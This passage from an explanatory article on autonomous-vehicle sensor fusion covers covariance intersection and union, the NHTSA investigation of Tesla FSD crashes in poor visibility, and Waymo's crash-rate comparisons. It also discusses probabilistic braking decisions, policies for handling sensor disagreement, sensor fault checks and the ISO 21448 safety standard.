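The same arithmetic supports his worry about complexity, though. Suppose the second sensor's errors are typically three times as large as the first's and it gets a tenth of the weight, as the microphones did in the earlier example with the camera. If the errors are independent, adding it reduces the variance by only 10%. If the errors have a correlation of r and the weights stay the same, the variance is 0.9 + 0.54r times that of the better sensor alone, so the second sensor makes the estimate worse once r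 exceeds about 0.19. Choosing weights that account for the correlation can avoid this loss.

These formulas cover only objects that both sensors have detected. A radar that barely improves the measured position of a visible truck may still be the only sensor that detects the truck in fog.

### Combining readings when the correlation is unknown

Engineers often can't measure how correlated the sensors' errors are, because the correlation changes with the weather, the road and the sensors' condition. Networks that share tracks can also count the same measurement more than once. If one ship sends a track to another, and the second ship adds its own data and sends the result back, the first ship may treat its original measurement as new evidence. After several exchanges, both ships could be very confident in a position that came mostly from a single reading.

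Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a solution in 1997 called covariance intersection. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, the rule is:

1 ÷ P = ω ÷ P₁ + (1 − ω) ÷ P₂

combined estimate = P × (ω × x₁ ÷ P₁ + (1 − ω) × x₂ ÷ P₂)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the system chooses the value that gives the smallest overall uncertainty. The ordinary formula for independent sensors adds the two precisions, but this formula takes a weighted average of them. As long as neither sensor's variance estimate is too low, the combined estimate won't be either, however the sensors' errors are correlated.

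The drawback of covariance intersection is a smaller gain in precision. When two equally good sensors measure a single distance, the combined variance is the same as for one sensor, because the rule allows for the possibility that their errors are identical. The rule helps more when the sensors have different strengths, such as a camera that is precise from side to side and a radar that is precise in distance. The table gives the standard deviation in each direction for this pair, with ω set to 0.5 for covariance intersection.

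| | Distance ahead | Side to side |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2.0 m | 0.2 m |
| Radar alone | 0.2 m | 2.0 m |
| Combined, assuming independence | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Combined by covariance intersection | 0.28 m | 0.28 m |

Covariance intersection assumes that both readings describe the same object, so it can't correct an association error. Given the earlier camera reading of 10 degrees and microphone reading of 20, it would return the camera's reading unchanged, with no sign of the conflict. A related method, covariance union, widens the uncertainty until it covers both readings, which here gives 15.4 degrees with a standard deviation of 5.5. That estimate is too imprecise to be much use for steering, but its wide uncertainty lets the next stage of the system detect that something is wrong.

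### Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, is investigating crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD steers and brakes the car, but the driver must supervise it. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

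NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines whether Tesla's FSD software detects that poor visibility has degraded its cameras and warns the driver in time, not whether Teslas need radar. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

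Tesla began developing an update to its detection of degraded cameras in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks that gaps in Tesla's data may have led it to report too few crashes, and is examining six more recent incidents.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 12 August to answer further questions. One concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents. NHTSA also asked about direct photon counting, a method that Tesla said in 2025 eliminates the effect of glare. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it didn't know which cars had the update.

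Radar might well have detected some of the vehicles that FSD missed. But we can't calculate a crash rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars without knowing how many miles the cars drove in poor visibility, and there is no comparison group of otherwise identical Teslas with working radar.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same five urban areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77. The human rate comes from police records, which Waymo adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

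In an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports of crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They also found a lower rate for Waymo, with 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles. The study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, and judging the reports was partly subjective.

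The two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on city streets, but neither analysis covers freeways. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so results from older miles may not apply to the cars now on the road. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that automatic emergency braking may therefore account for much of the difference.

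Neither Waymo's record nor the Tesla investigation isolates the effect of sensor choice. Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in their sensors, software, constant attention, detailed maps and remote support. Waymo has published no crash rate for a version that uses only cameras. Comparing the two companies doesn't isolate the effect either, because a Tesla with FSD has a supervising driver and a Waymo car doesn't. Thirumalai himself told Mathews that the lack of comparable safety metrics rules out a statistical comparison with other systems.

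A fairer test would be to train the same driving software with and without lidar and radar, then run both versions on the same routes. The versions need separate training because switching off a sensor that the software was trained to use exaggerates that sensor's value, as happened when Essl and colleagues removed BEVFusion's lidar.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison involves phantom braking, when a car slows sharply for no visible reason. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) notes that complaints rose when Tesla switched from cameras and radar to cameras alone. If radar had caused most of the false braking, complaints should have fallen. But complaints also rose after Tesla announced a recall for phantom braking in 2021, so publicity may explain part of the increase.

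### How likely is the reading that only one sensor reports?

Musk's question assumes that one sensor has to win every time. Which one is more likely to be right actually depends on the conditions.

The numbers in this example are invented. One scene in 10,000 contains a stopped car in the lane. The camera misses one stopped car in 100 and never reports one that isn't there. The radar also misses one in 100, but in one of every 500 scenes without a stopped car, it mistakes something else, such as a metal sign, for one. The two sensors' errors are independent.

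Suppose a million scenes contain 100 stopped cars. The camera misses one of them, which the radar will almost certainly detect, but the radar also reports about 2,000 cars that don't exist. When only the radar reports a car, the chance that it's real is therefore about one in 2,000, so a machine that braked hard each time would almost always be braking for nothing.

Now suppose glare makes the camera miss half the stopped cars. The radar detects about 50 cars that the camera misses and still makes about 2,000 false reports, so the chance that a radar-only report is real rises to about one in 40. Always trusting the camera would be reasonable in clear weather, but in glare it would mean missing half the stopped cars.

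The costs matter as well as the probability. Braking is worthwhile if:

chance of a real car × cost of hitting it > chance of a false alarm × cost of braking for nothing

Braking makes sense in clear weather only if hitting the car would be at least about 2,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, but in glare 40 times would be enough. Gentle braking does less harm than hard braking, so it makes sense at a lower probability that the car is there.

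### What each policy costs

| When sensors disagree | Works best when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trust a fixed sensor | That sensor is better in almost all conditions | Its mistakes go uncorrected |
| Weight each sensor by its current reliability | The system can measure reliability as conditions change | A wrong estimate gives a bad sensor more influence |
| Keep both hypotheses | More data will soon settle the question | Delay and extra computation |
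| Act on the more dangerous hypothesis | False alarms are rare or cheap | False braking and swerving |
| Slow down or stop | There is a safe place to stop | Blocked traffic and rear-end collisions |
| Hand over to a person | The person is attentive and has time | A late or confused response |

Keeping both hypotheses preserves the evidence needed to correct a mistake, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten unresolved choices between two options give 1,024 possible versions of the scene, so trackers have to discard the least likely ones. The car still has to act in the meantime, and it can often choose an action that is acceptable under either hypothesis, such as easing off the accelerator and leaving more space.

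Acting on the more dangerous hypothesis can itself be dangerous. The crew of the Vincennes had orders to presume that an unidentified aircraft from Iran was an enemy, which protected the ship but endangered anyone aboard a civilian aircraft. For a car, the usual problem is false braking. Uber worried about it enough to add the one-second delay that contributed to the severity of the Tempe crash.

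The harm from false braking depends on how hard the car brakes and what is behind it. In the Tesla phantom-braking cases, drivers reported losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speeds, but no car came to a complete stop. NHTSA closed that investigation in July 2026. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency had found little safety risk and that reported incidents had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026. Using more sensors doesn't necessarily lead to more rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars.

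Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, and after the October 2023 collision in San Francisco, the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. A system therefore needs to check what is around and underneath the car before it treats a manoeuvre as safe.

Handing control to the driver works only if the warning comes early enough. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond travels 63 to 94 metres before reacting. NHTSA asked Tesla why it had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asked about public statements that could encourage drivers to pay less attention, including a post in which Musk seemed to say that texting with FSD on was acceptable in some traffic.

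For a car, the most sensible combination is probably to slow gently when the sensors first seriously disagree, keep considering both hypotheses while more readings arrive, and brake hard once a collision becomes likely enough. This requires a good estimate of how well each sensor is working.

### Checking the sensors

A sensor's own data can reveal some faults. Software can look for blur, low contrast or overexposed patches in a camera image, or for an unusual drop in the number of lidar returns. Each check can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. NHTSA asked Tesla to count both kinds of error in its checks for degraded cameras, and to describe any trade-offs from its efforts to reduce false braking.

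Another check compares each reading with the system's prediction. For a position in two dimensions, the scaled squared distance between them (the d² used in the tracker's gate) should average 2. If it averages 6 for several seconds, the sensor is probably less accurate than the system assumes, or the system is assigning readings to the wrong track. A single large value is weaker evidence, since the object may have turned or braked.

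Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault in either one, but it can miss an error they share. If each sensor's error has variance σ² and the two errors have correlation r, the difference between the readings has variance 2σ² × (1 − r). At a correlation of 0.8, this is a fifth of the variance for independent sensors. Unusually close agreement can therefore be a sign of shared error, provided that engineers have already measured each sensor's total error against a more accurate reference.

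A camera-only car can still compare images from overlapping cameras, or compare the movement in its images with its wheel speed. But it can't use radar to detect a vehicle ahead that is hidden by fog.

### ISO 21448 and failures without a fault

Most safety engineering for car electronics concerns malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a software bug, which ISO 26262 covers. A fusion error can occur even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

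The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. This can be a performance limit, such as a camera's poor range in fog, or a gap in the specification, such as Uber's failure to allow for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. A triggering condition turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. For a camera-only system, low sun could be the triggering condition, and a driver who has stopped watching the road would be an example of foreseeable misuse.

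Developers following ISO 21448 first look for insufficiencies in the system and the conditions that trigger them, and assess the risk. They then reduce that risk by improving the system, restricting where it can operate or changing how it hands over to the driver. Next, they test known dangerous scenarios, search for new ones, and keep monitoring the system once it is on the road. The standard doesn't require any particular set of sensors or any one policy for handling disagreement between them. A company could in principle use it to justify cameras alone, but it would have to show that the remaining risk in glare and fog was acceptable.

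Unknown scenarios are the hardest part. If a combination of conditions has caused no crashes in 271 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such crashes is still about 1.1 per 100 million miles. That limit applies only to similar driving, so miles on city streets can't rule out a fusion error that occurs on freeways.
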